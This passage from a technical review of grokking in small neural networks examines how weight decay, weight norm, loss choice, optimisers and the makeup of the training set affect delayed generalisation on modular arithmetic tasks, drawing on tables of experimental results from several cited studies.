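Just below the upper threshold, Λ has to climb almost all the way to its balance point, and its growth fades as it gets there. With ay = 1, Λ_g = 0.8 and a starting value of Λ = 0.4, the theory gives these times, measured as learning rate times steps in normalised units:

| λ | Λ* | Time to reach Λ_g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 22.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 5.6 |
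| 0.10 | 0.905 | 3.8 |
| 0.14 | 0.870 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.820 | 4.3 |
| 0.22 | 0.804 | 6.2 |
| 0.224 | 0.801 | 8.3 |
| 0.225 or more | 0.800 or less | Never |

The best λ is about 0.14, roughly 60% of the threshold, and the time varies by less than a quarter between 0.1 and 0.2. At much smaller values the time is nearly proportional to 1/λ. As λ approaches the threshold the time grows without limit, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold reduction in the remaining gap adds about the same amount. Above the optimum, serious slowing is therefore limited to a narrow range near the threshold. The calculation assumes that the error settles much faster than Λ moves, which is reasonable only when λ is small compared with Λ. The times at larger λ are therefore rough, but the balance point doesn't depend on this assumption.

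The noise model also predicts slower learning near its threshold. With 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and c starting at 0.1, the time to reach 95% rises from 1,900 without decay to 2,500 at λ = 0.0001 and 3,900 at λ = 0.00016. It becomes infinite at the threshold, just under 0.00017. Ladewig and colleagues also describe this kind of slowing at the gradual transitions of linear networks with one hidden layer.

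In the noise model, though, the true feature grows fastest with no decay, because the ordinary training loss drives its growth and decay only opposes it. In the feature-growth theory, an intermediate value is best because decay also produces the error that drives feature growth. So an upper threshold alone doesn't imply that some decay is better than none.

### The upper limit in the two grids

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* compared these limits with its grid of two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 23. The grid combined 84 learning rates between 0.1 and 100 with 90 values of λ, as set in PyTorch, between 0.000005 and 0.002. Above the range of λ in which networks generalised, strong decay also made them lose their fit to the training set. In one run at λ = 0.00125, training accuracy rose to 95% and then fell to 20%.

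The paper puts the upper threshold at λ = 0.00070 and the limit for fitting at λ = 0.00084. Only about three of the 90 values lie between them. The theory allows a wide range in which a network can fit the training set but never generalise, though in this experiment that range was very narrow. Most of the failures at strong decay were therefore failures to fit, so they are little evidence about generalisation in particular.

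The figure of 0.00070 is also less certain than it looks. It comes from a curve fitted to the boundary between memorising and generalising networks, using values of λ up to 0.00070. Because the curve must be finite at every point used, the fit could not have placed the threshold below 0.00070, and it placed it at that limit. The fitted values also imply that Λ grows by only 0.03% before the network generalises, and the fit includes a free factor of about 25 to correct the times. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* treats these as effective quantities rather than measurements of feature growth. Measuring Λ in networks on either side of the threshold would be a much stronger test.

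The grid gives better support for the 1/(ηλ) scaling, most clearly in the step at which networks first reached 10% test accuracy. The boundary at weak decay fits less closely. The smallest learning rate that worked scaled as λ^−1.17, whereas the simple law predicts an exponent of −1 and the fitted curve gives −0.90.

The transformer grid combined 42 learning rates with 45 values of λ, and each run lasted 60,000 steps. The transformers also failed when decay was too strong or the learning rate too high, but the paper did not estimate an upper threshold for them. Among those that generalised, the median time to first reach 80% test accuracy was 0.92 decay times. The paper used 80% here because transformers often passed 10% early and then fell back. Each grid used one training split and one random seed, so neither shows how much the upper threshold varies between runs.

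### Much higher limits with AdamW

Networks trained with AdamW tolerate far stronger decay. In the λ sweep of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, all ten networks generalised at λ = 1, three of ten at λ = 2, and none at λ = 5. The three that generalised at λ = 2 took about 43,700 steps on average, compared with 2,100 at λ = 1. The time rose about 20-fold, whereas a 1/λ law would have halved it, so this looks like the slowing that both theories predict near a threshold. Some of the other seven networks at λ = 2 might have generalised with longer training.

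The paper attributes the failures to the lack of a gap between the norm when the networks fitted the training set and the norm at the end. At λ = 2, the squared norm was about 600 at both points, so decay had no high-norm memorising solution to shrink. But this would explain a missing delay better than a failure to generalise. In the paper's runs on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden input bits contain an odd number of ones, the norm rose after fitting and the networks generalised with no delay. At λ = 5, the paper gives no norm at the time of fitting, which suggests those networks never fitted the training set.

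The limit was different in other experiments. In the 12,000-parameter networks of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, the success rate fell from 90% at λ = 0.1 to zero at λ = 1, where the average best test accuracy was 2%. Verma's four-layer transformers generalised fastest at λ = 2 and collapsed at λ = 10, where every attention head produced the same pattern. Most of the one-layer transformers in the *Delay Law* sweep failed at λ = 2, even though the modulus, training fraction and learning rate were the same as Verma's, so the upper threshold does not depend on the task alone.

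One possible reason for the difference is that AdamW keeps every weight roughly between −1/λ and 1/λ. That limit is 1 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 2 and 0.1 at λ = 10. A larger network can spread the same computation over more and smaller weights, so it should tolerate a tighter limit. The results are consistent with this, but the networks also differ in depth and other design choices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

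Plain gradient descent tolerates much less decay than AdamW. In the *Delay Law* comparison of optimisers, it could not fit the training set at λ = 1. That value is more than a thousand times the fitting limit in the modulo-23 grid, although the two experiments used different losses and networks. A λ that is moderate for AdamW can therefore be far above the upper threshold for another optimiser.

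## Is weight decay the cause?

The claim that weight decay causes delayed generalisation could mean that decay is necessary, so that no network generalises late without it; that it is sufficient, so that a network trained with some decay always learns the rule eventually; or that it sets the timing, so that changing λ changes when a network generalises. Experiments contradict the first two as general claims. The evidence that decay affects timing is much stronger, although other ways of controlling the size of the weights, or of the scores they produce, can have the same effect.

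### Decay without generalisation

The claim that weight decay is sufficient for generalisation is the easiest to reject. Varma and colleagues' networks lost the rule when their training set became too small, even though weight decay was still on, and no amount of decay can enable a network to find a rule in a random Latin square.

Decay can also be too strong. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) trained two-layer networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.03. The networks generalised at λ = 0.1 and λ = 2 but failed at 10 and 50. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, λ = 50 would multiply every weight by 1 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.5 at each step, so decay alone would keep reversing the weights' signs.

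### Loss at a fixed weight norm

The best-known argument for a causal role, from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), is that weight decay brings the weight norm into a range where networks generalise. Liu et al. trained networks at a series of fixed norms by rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm, giving an L-shaped curve. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and rose on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve.

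On this account, a network with large starting weights quickly reaches a nearby fit to the training data, but the norm of its weights is too large for good generalisation. After that, only weight decay shrinks the norm towards a suitable value. As in the linear models, the wait, measured in decay times, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the norm must shrink, so a network that starts at twice the suitable norm needs about 0.7 decay times.

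Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this on a small regression task, training one network to imitate another from 100 examples. With starting weights at twice their usual size, the network did not generalise without decay. With decay, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the decay strength λ, while the time to fit the training set stayed the same. With starting weights at half their usual size, the network generalised quickly at every decay strength, even zero.

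Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested this more directly by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 while holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value. Accuracy on the training and test pairs rose almost together, so the delay nearly vanished without any fall in the norm.

One of their experiments fits the account less well. A network that predicted a property of molecules, started at three times the usual norm and trained with no weight decay, still showed a sharp late drop in test loss. They attribute this to some implicit form of regularisation, meaning a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from the training method.

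### Generalising without decay

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, removed nearly everything that might act as regularisation. The network had two layers and no biases, and its hidden units squared their input. Gromov trained it on 49% of the addition table modulo 97 with squared loss and plain full-batch gradient descent. The network generalised late and suddenly, and its weight norms began to grow as it did.

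The network had learned a version of the circle method, as Gromov showed by writing down weights that solve the task. A hidden unit with frequency k adds cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂), where w = 2πk/p and the φs are fixed shifts, or phases. Squaring this sum produces several waves, including

cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂).

The output layer multiplies the result by cos(wc + φ₃) for each candidate answer c. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, every unit contributes a wave that peaks at the correct answer, while the other waves have random phases and largely cancel. The trained networks approximately satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, with or without regularisation.

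Decay was unnecessary here partly because the training loss was still above zero when training accuracy reached 100%. The correct answers already had the highest scores, but the scores still differed from their targets, so the loss gradient kept changing the weights. Gromov suggests that, beyond some point, the network could reduce the loss further only by learning the right features. Adding decay or using an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW shortened training and reduced the data the network needed.

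In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern at p = 23, again with squared loss, plain gradient descent and no decay. Their network's weight norm also rose, although they trained on 90% of the table, which left only about 53 pairs for testing. They attribute the delay to the network leaving the kernel regime late, and demonstrate this on a simpler task.

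In that task the correct output is ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction that the network must learn. Its initial features represent linear functions of x much more strongly than quadratic ones. The network therefore first fits the training examples with a largely linear function, which is useless on new inputs, and the test loss rises. Later its weights align with β and the test loss falls. With D input dimensions, the initial kernel would need on the order of D² examples to learn the full rule, but a network that changes its features can learn it from far fewer.

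Kumar and colleagues controlled the length of the kernel regime by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. They also subtracted the initial output and adjusted the learning rate to keep early training comparable. At α = 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features hardly change while the network fits its training examples. With the same starting weights, a larger α lengthened the delay before generalisation and a small enough α removed it.

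They then varied both α and the weight decay λ in a one-layer transformer. At α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the delay before generalisation was long. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 at λ = 5 brought it back. This fits their suggestion that weight decay helps by pushing a network out of the kernel regime. However, the transformer's loss departed from the kernel prediction early in training, well before the transformer generalised, and they conclude that leaving the kernel regime is a sufficient but not necessary explanation for delayed generalisation.

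Generalisation can be delayed even when the features don't change. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) solves the training of linear networks exactly, in terms of how the inputs vary in the training set and in general. In this solution, the delay depends on regularisation, the number of examples, the number of inputs and outputs, and the starting weights.

Ordinary linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose a weight is off by 1 along a direction in which new inputs have a mean square of 1, but the training inputs have a mean square of only 0.001. The mistake adds 1 to the mean squared test error and 0.001 to the training error. Training without decay still corrects the weight, but very slowly. At η = 0.1, the weight's error takes about 10,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its initial size. In linear models, then, decay or some similar pressure is necessary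 only for directions that the training set does not constrain at all.

Levi and colleagues also warn that a sudden rise in accuracy can be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, for example, counted a regression answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. If errors follow a normal distribution, a drop in their typical size from 1 to 0.1 raises this accuracy only from 0.8% to 8%, and a further drop to 0.01 raises it to 68%. Accuracy would therefore show a long plateau followed by a jump even if the error declined steadily.

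*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar-Sinai, 2024) presents a solvable model whose delay requires neither regularisation nor rounding error. Delays also occur without weight decay in the noise model of *Statistical Vignettes* and with the sparse and low-rank penalties of Notsawo and colleagues.

Clauw and colleagues obtained generalisation with λ set to zero and the starting weights multiplied by 8, but they also held the weight norm constant during training. This replaced one control on the norm with another, which weakens the run as evidence that weight decay is not the cause.

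### Why cross-entropy stops without decay

Most of these examples use squared loss, whereas transformers trained on modular addition usually use cross-entropy and often fail to generalise without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to rounding error.

Cross-entropy begins by turning the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives answer c the probability

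e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k).

Once the network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering this loss by enlarging its weights, which scales up the scores without changing any answer. In a three-layer network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by eight. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the network had fitted the training set, its updates pointed increasingly in the direction of the existing weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between updates and weights reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

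The scores therefore keep growing until the computer can no longer add their exponentials accurately. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct answer's score is about 16 higher than the others, their exponentials are too small relative to its own to change the sum. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly zero, and the gradient for that answer disappears. Doubling the weights of the three-layer network would turn a lead of 2 into a lead of 16.

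To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With large training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the rounding errors appeared. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the errors and the stall but could not prevent them indefinitely, since it only raises the critical lead from about 16 to about 36. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, rounding stopped learning before test accuracy had improved at all, even in 64-bit arithmetic. In a separate run, they artificially removed the gradient for the correct answers while a network was partway through generalising, and learning stopped then too.

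They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

For scores of 100 and −100 this gives 101 and about 0.01, which a computer can add without losing the smaller number. With this change, called StableMax, the network trained on 40% of the pairs generalised without decay while its weight norm rose substantially. Its output weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, which suggests that the circle method can form without decay to remove what is left of a memorised table.

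StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so it is a less specific test than the change in precision. The result is still clear evidence that networks can generalise on this task without weight decay or a falling norm.

Rounding explains why learning stops, but the growth of the scores may also explain why generalisation is late. To prevent that growth, Prieto and colleagues designed ⊥Grad, which removes from the gradient g the part that points along the weights w:

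g − ((w · g)/(w · w)) w.

If w = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), the part removed is (0.36, 0.48), which leaves (0.64, −0.48). The remainder is at right angles to w, so a small step along it changes the direction of the weights but hardly changes their length.

Networks trained with ⊥Grad and no weight decay reached full training and test accuracy at almost the same time. One transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps. On addition, ⊥Grad was also faster than training with the best decay strength tested. By Pythagoras's theorem, a plain gradient descent step at right angles to the weights can never reduce their norm, so a falling norm cannot explain why these networks generalised.

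Weight decay also limits the same growth, but less directly. Early in training, larger scores reduce the loss by more than they increase the decay penalty, so the weights keep growing. Later the two effects balance, and the remaining updates mostly change the direction of the weights. On this view, decay both prevents the rounding failure and eventually ends the delay.

The explanation doesn't cover every network that needs decay. Prieto and colleagues also report that networks with more than one hidden layer, trained with squared loss and no decay, failed to generalise at every output scale they tried. Squared loss uses no softmax and penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so runaway scores cannot explain these failures.

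### Step size relative to the weights

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that weight decay helps mainly by keeping weight vectors short enough for updates to change the features. The longer a weight vector is, the less an update of a given size changes its direction.

They measure this with the effective learning rate. For Adam, this rate is η/‖w‖, because Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient. For plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖², at least in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. In such a network, doubling the weights halves the gradient, and each step is also measured against a weight norm twice as large, so the effective rate falls to a quarter.

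Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one set of runs they let the weight norm vary, and in the other they periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently. The others needed strong weight decay to do as well, and for them the learning rate mattered more than the weight decay.

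Another experiment fixed the norm and changed the effective learning rate in the middle of training. The networks first trained at a learning rate too low for generalisation, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed the features and produced generalisation, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. This is strong evidence that a network can remain stuck because its updates are too small, and that it can start learning again without a fall in its total norm.

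But a high effective rate was not always enough. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, the networks with rescaled weights failed completely. The normalised signals made the attention patterns too sharp to train easily. Applying decay to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers solved the problem, so in this design decay had a second function that a higher learning rate could not replace.

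### Intervening on the weight norm

If decay sets the timing of generalisation through the weight norm, changing the norm directly should change the timing. Khanh and colleagues, in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first measured the norm at which generalisation begins in ordinary training. In two-layer networks at p = 59 and λ = 1, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3, the norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold change in the learning rate, although the time to generalise changed sevenfold.

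Manir and Rupa also found similar norms at generalisation across five networks of equal width, with a spread of 14.5%. This similarity could mean that the critical weight norm is a threshold a network has to cross. But its value depends on λ and p, and it could simply be the norm a network has when it finishes learning the rule.

Khanh and colleagues therefore held the norm at a chosen multiple of its critical value (54.6), starting shortly after memorisation. Networks with the same seed had the same starting weights, training pairs and early training. The table gives the median number of steps, over 16 seeds, to reach 90% test accuracy at the lowest and highest learning rates.

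| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85 × critical) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (critical) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15 × critical) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30 × critical) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at all four norms, so the critical norm is not a threshold, but the norm had a large effect on how long they took. Over most of the range, the time grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by its critical value, so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubled the time. At 1.30 times the critical norm and η = 0.001, no network had generalised by step 20,000, but every network did in a longer repeat. Khanh and colleagues had concluded from earlier, shorter runs that a high norm prevents generalisation. The right-hand side of the U-shaped curve in *Omnigrok* might also depend partly on how long the networks trained.

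These runs also bear on whether decay is necessary. AdamW's decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor, and rescaling them to a fixed norm undoes this almost exactly. So decay had practically no effect after the norm was fixed, even though λ was nominally 1, but the networks still learned the rule.

The effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, cannot explain these results by itself. It was about 30% higher for a network held at norm 71.0 with η = 0.002 than for one held at 46.4 with η = 0.001. If only that ratio mattered, the first network should have generalised sooner, but it took 23,168 steps and the second took 1,492. Raising the learning rate eightfold did shorten training, by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2.

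Khanh and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then let training continue freely. The time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. Starting with smaller weights made little difference in these networks for the same reason.

The effect of the norm also depends on the type of network. In a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, the time to generalise rose even more steeply with the norm, from 718 steps at 0.85 times the critical value to 73,966 at 1.15 times. With layer normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied widely and only the norm of the output layer stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm in this network at most doubled the time to generalise. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker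 decay.

The norm probably acts through the size of the scores. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes a test of this using temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax and so changes their scale without changing the weights. Under cross-entropy, the scale of the scores accounted for most of the delay that a higher norm produced. This agrees with another result from Prieto and colleagues, whose networks generalised without weight decay when trained with a penalty on the size of the scores.

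### When removing decay stops generalisation

The results conflict much less once we separate them by loss, network and starting scale:

| Setup | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|
| Two layers, squared loss, plain gradient descent (Gromov; Kumar and colleagues) | Generalises late, given enough data |
| More than one hidden layer, squared loss (Prieto and colleagues) | Does not generalise |
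| Two hidden layers, cross-entropy, 40% of pairs (Prieto and colleagues) | Does not generalise |
| The same network with StableMax or ⊥Grad (Prieto and colleagues) | Generalises, late with StableMax and promptly with ⊥Grad |
| Small regression network, starting weights doubled (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) | Does not generalise within 100,000 steps |
| The same network, starting weights halved (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) | Generalises quickly |

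Weight decay matters most under cross-entropy with a small training set, where a network can easily fit its examples and then keep reducing the loss by enlarging its scores. More data can make decay unnecessary, because the network may learn the rule before rounding errors stop its training. A smaller starting scale helps in some networks, but Prieto and colleagues found no output scale that made their cross-entropy networks generalise without decay.

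The optimiser also matters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the gradients can become so small that adding them leaves the stored weights unchanged, so learning stops before any failure in the softmax. Adam largely avoids this by enlarging small gradients. It also produces occasional spikes in the loss, after which some networks generalise without decay. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the spikes move a network away from the region where rounding has stopped it, though they haven't shown this. That mechanism might explain how the division network of Power and colleagues generalised without decay after nearly a million steps.

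The timing of decay's removal also matters. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had already learned a task with nested brackets kept its accuracy after decay was switched off. The paper concludes that decay drives the later compression of the weights, not generalisation. The experiment supports the claim about compression, but it cannot show what caused generalisation, because the network had already learned the rule before decay was switched off.

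## How the training set changes the effect

A network can generalise promptly, late or never at the same λ, depending on its training set. Nanda and colleagues varied the training fraction and found that the delay shrank as the fraction rose, until the test loss fell together with the training loss. Manir and Rupa trained on only 20% of the addition table because larger fractions remove the delay they wanted to study. Two training sets of the same size can also lead to opposite results, so size is only part of the explanation.

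### Where a critical size comes from

Varma and colleagues explained the critical dataset size by comparing the weight norms of two solutions. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had earlier derived one from the embeddings alone, for ordinary addition without wrapping around. Suppose the training set contains i + j and m + n, two sums with the same answer. A decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can fit both only if

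φ(i) + φ(j) = φ(m) + φ(n).

Each such coincidence adds a linear equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced points on a line, though their position and spacing can still vary. These embeddings form every possible parallelogram, so the decoder can reuse its answers for unseen sums.

Pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 give 55 sums if i + j and j + i count as one. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set usually determines the line once it contains about 40% of these sums. In their experiments, the time a network took to form the parallelograms also changed sharply near 40%.

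The theory also predicts how many steps this takes. Training removes different departures from the line at different rates, and the process takes a few times 1/(ημ) steps, where μ is the slowest of these rates. μ is usually zero below the critical size and grows with the training set above it. Weight decay does not appear in these equations, so in this model whether the embeddings become orderly depends only on the training set, and how soon they do depends on the training set and η. The measured times agreed only roughly with the prediction, perhaps because the theory leaves out the training of the decoder.

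Training sets of the same size can yield different equations, depending on which sums they contain. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 give ten sums, so a training set of four sums contains 40% of them. A training set of 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 yields two equations, which are enough to force all four embeddings into even spacing (though the decoder would still need an example of each remaining answer). A training set of 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3 yields none, because its four answers are all different.

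### Coverage and the number of answers

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* measured critical training set sizes for a harder task. Its 12,000-parameter networks received four digits a, b, c and d and had to output ab + cd modulo M, so there were 10,000 possible inputs for every M. A network counted as generalising if its best test accuracy reached 70%. With M = 7, none of three networks generalised when trained on 5% of the inputs, but all three did with 10%. With M = 10, none of five generalised with 10%, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%.

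The number of possible answers, M, seems to matter more than the formula. With 2,000 training examples, raising M from 8 to 10 reduced the number of networks that generalised from ten out of ten to four, while replacing ab + cd with (a + b)(c + d) at M = 10 reduced it only from four to three. A smaller M did not always help, however. On a three-digit task with 30% of the inputs used for training, all ten networks generalised at M = 6 and none did at M = 5, which the paper links to 5 dividing the ten digits evenly.

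In modular addition, a larger p seems to make generalisation easier at a given training fraction. With λ = 1 and 30% of the table used for training, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised with p = 113 but not with p = 53. This is compatible with the effect of M, because raising p enlarges the whole table, so a fixed fraction contains more examples of each answer, while raising M divides the same 10,000 inputs among more answers, which leaves fewer examples of each.

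Some of the failures at low coverage may have occurred because training ended too soon. The networks trained for a set number of passes through the training set in batches of 16, so those with larger training sets took more steps. At the default settings (η = 0.003, λ = 0.01 and at least 1,200 passes), training would have lasted about 1.1 decay times with 5% of the inputs and 9 with 40%. The comparison between moduli avoids this problem because networks with equal coverage took equal numbers of steps.

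The paper's networks learned a + b modulo 10 much more often at λ = 0.1 than at the default λ, so the critical sizes might have been smaller with stronger decay. However, the paper did not repeat the coverage measurements at other values of λ.

### Does distance in the table matter?

Gu, Chen and colleagues argue that the arrangement of the training pairs limits the accuracy a network can reach. They treat the addition table as a grid and count the distance between two pairs in steps along its rows and columns, so (60, 51) and (61, 50) are 2 apart. The proof of their Theorem 3.10 has a gap, but the claim can be tested by checking whether accuracy falls when the training pairs no longer closely surround the test pairs.

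Theorem 3.12 turns this into a minimum training fraction α. Suppose each training pair covers the C pairs that lie closer to it than some reach, counting itself. A random training set then leaves any given pair uncovered with a probability of about e^(−αC). Of the p² pairs in the table, about p²e^(−αC) remain uncovered, and this number is below 1 when

α ≥ 2 ln p / C.

At p = 97, a reach of 4 gives C = 25 and α = 0.37, while a reach of 5 gives C = 41 and α = 0.22. Gu, Chen and colleagues do not measure the reach. Since the two values of α lie on either side of the 30% they used, the formula can fit their results without having predicted them.

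The formula also counts pairs that don't meet the condition in Theorem 3.10, which requires a nearby pair with the same answer. Of the 41 pairs within a reach of 5, only five have the same answer. These are (i, j) itself and the four pairs reached by adding 1 or 2 to one number and subtracting the same amount from the other. If the formula counted only same-answer pairs, it would require 183% of the table at C = 5. Reducing that to 30% would take C = 31, which includes pairs up to 30 steps away, and these are hardly nearby on a 97 × 97 grid.

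### Removing squares and strips

To test the claim, Gu, Chen and colleagues excluded an area of the table from training and trained on a random 30% of the remaining pairs, with p = 97 and λ = 1. They tested on all the other pairs, including those in the excluded area. The area was either a square, where both numbers lay between 0 and k, or a strip, where only the first number had to lie in such a range.

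The paper reports accuracy on the whole test set, but we can estimate accuracy inside the excluded square. At k = 60, the square contains 61² = 3,721 pairs. The network trained on 1,706 of the other 5,688 pairs, leaving 3,982 for testing. Its best accuracy of 57.3% on all 7,703 test pairs means about 4,415 correct answers. If it answered all 3,982 test pairs outside the square correctly, it got about 433 right inside, or 12%.

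| Excluded area | Training pairs, as a share of the table | Best test accuracy | Estimated accuracy inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 31 wide | 26.9% | 99.0% | 93% |
| Square, 41 wide | 24.6% | 84.5% | 35% |
| Square, 51 wide | 21.7% | 77.4% | 36% |
| Square, 56 wide | 20.0% | 62.1% | 9% |
| Square, 61 wide | 18.1% | 57.3% | 12% |
| Strip, 41 wide | 17.3% | 89.9% | 80% |
| Strip, 51 wide | 14.2% | 80.1% | 68% |
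| Strip, 61 wide | 11.1% | 33.3% | 6% |
| Strip, 68 wide | 9.0% | 7.6% | – |

The estimates are lower limits because any mistakes outside the area would mean more correct answers inside it. The widest strip has no estimate because the network gave fewer correct answers in total than there were test pairs outside the strip.

These results confirm that a large gap in the training set can prevent full generalisation. But the training set also shrinks as the gap grows, from 30% of the table with nothing excluded to 18% with the largest square and 9% with the widest strip. Gu, Chen and colleagues report no control runs with equally small random training sets. With the widest strip, the network failed even on many pairs outside the strip, so it may simply have had too little data.

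Training set size is a less convincing explanation for the squares. With the 56-wide square left out, the network trained on 1,882 pairs. Manir and Rupa's transformers trained on the same number, selected at random, and passed 99% accuracy. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap itself did some harm.

Gu, Chen and colleagues report that accuracy began to rise around epoch 5,000 with a random 30% of the table, but around epoch 1,500 with a 31-wide square excluded. They do not explain the difference, and in other experiments less data consistently lengthens the delay, so the timings are weak evidence about the effect of arrangement.

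### Why grid distance cannot be the cause

Multiplying every number by 2 modulo 97 preserves addition, because if a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c. This relabelling turns the numbers 0 to 30 into the even numbers from 0 to 60. A 31-wide square of excluded pairs therefore becomes a set of isolated cells, each with non-excluded neighbours on all four sides, and the gap measured on the grid almost disappears.

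Swapping the labels doesn't affect the network's chances of learning, though, because it receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols with random starting embeddings. Grid distance predicts different results for two versions of the same problem, so it cannot be what limits accuracy. MED has the same weakness because it depends on numerical order. Experiments with Latin squares support this objection. Gu, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table, and their networks still learned addition.

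Distance between learned embeddings might still matter. Multiplication turns consecutive numbers into equally spaced ones, and on a circle of the right frequency these form an unbroken arc. A test could exclude all pairs made from 61 randomly chosen numbers and compare the accuracy with that for the numbers 0 to 60. If the accuracy were the same, even this kind of distance would be irrelevant, and the cause would be that certain numbers never appear together in training.

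The strips provide further evidence against grid distance as the explanation. The network did slightly better with a 51-wide strip than with a 51-wide square (80.1% compared with 77.4%), although with the strip it had a third fewer training pairs and a larger share of the test pairs lay inside the gap. If grid distance determined difficulty, the square should have been easier. A pair inside the square is never farther from the edge than the same pair inside the strip, and it is often closer because the square also has edges above and below.

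The order of the numbers may explain the difference. If the strip excludes (20, 80), the training set can still contain (80, 20), which has the same answer. A square that excludes one of these pairs also excludes the other. In the 51-wide strip, 2,346 pairs have a mirror image outside it. If the network answered all 2,346 correctly, its accuracy on the other 2,601 was 38%, close to the 36% for the square of the same size. The agreement is poorer at a width of 41, where the same calculation gives 53% for the strip, compared with 35% for the square.

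### Mirror pairs

Two studies tested the role of mirror pairs (a + b and b + a). Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53. When they kept only one order of each sum and trained on half of the remaining pairs, test accuracy peaked at 85%. When they trained on 80%, the network generalised.

Removing the mirror pairs also cuts the dataset from 2,809 pairs to 1,431. Salah and Yevick controlled for this by raising p to 75, which gives 2,850 pairs without mirrors. Accuracy improved substantially but still fell short of 100%, so the smaller dataset accounts for only part of the effect.

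The two training sets also differ in how many distinct sums they contain. A random half of the full table includes about 75% of the sums in at least one order, since the chance of missing both orders is a quarter. A random half of the reduced table includes only 50%. Removing the mirror pairs therefore cut the number of distinct sums in Salah and Yevick's training set by about a third. Training on 80% of the reduced table raised the share to 80%, slightly more than in the original training set.

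In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) varied which pairs were in the training set but not how many. They trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. The network generalised late with a random split, but when they always kept the mirror pairs (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, test accuracy stayed low in all ten runs, each with a different seed and split. Delayed generalisation gradually returned as they reduced the share of mirror pairs kept together towards 70%.

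If s is this share, the training set contains a fraction 1 − s/2 of the distinct sums, and a fraction 1 − s of the test pairs have a mirror image in it. (These formulas ignore the 97 pairs with two equal numbers.)

| Mirror pairs on the same side | Distinct sums in the training set | Test pairs with a mirror image in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | No generalisation |
| 70% | 65% | 30% | Delayed generalisation returns |
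| 50% (random split) | 75% | 50% | Delayed generalisation |

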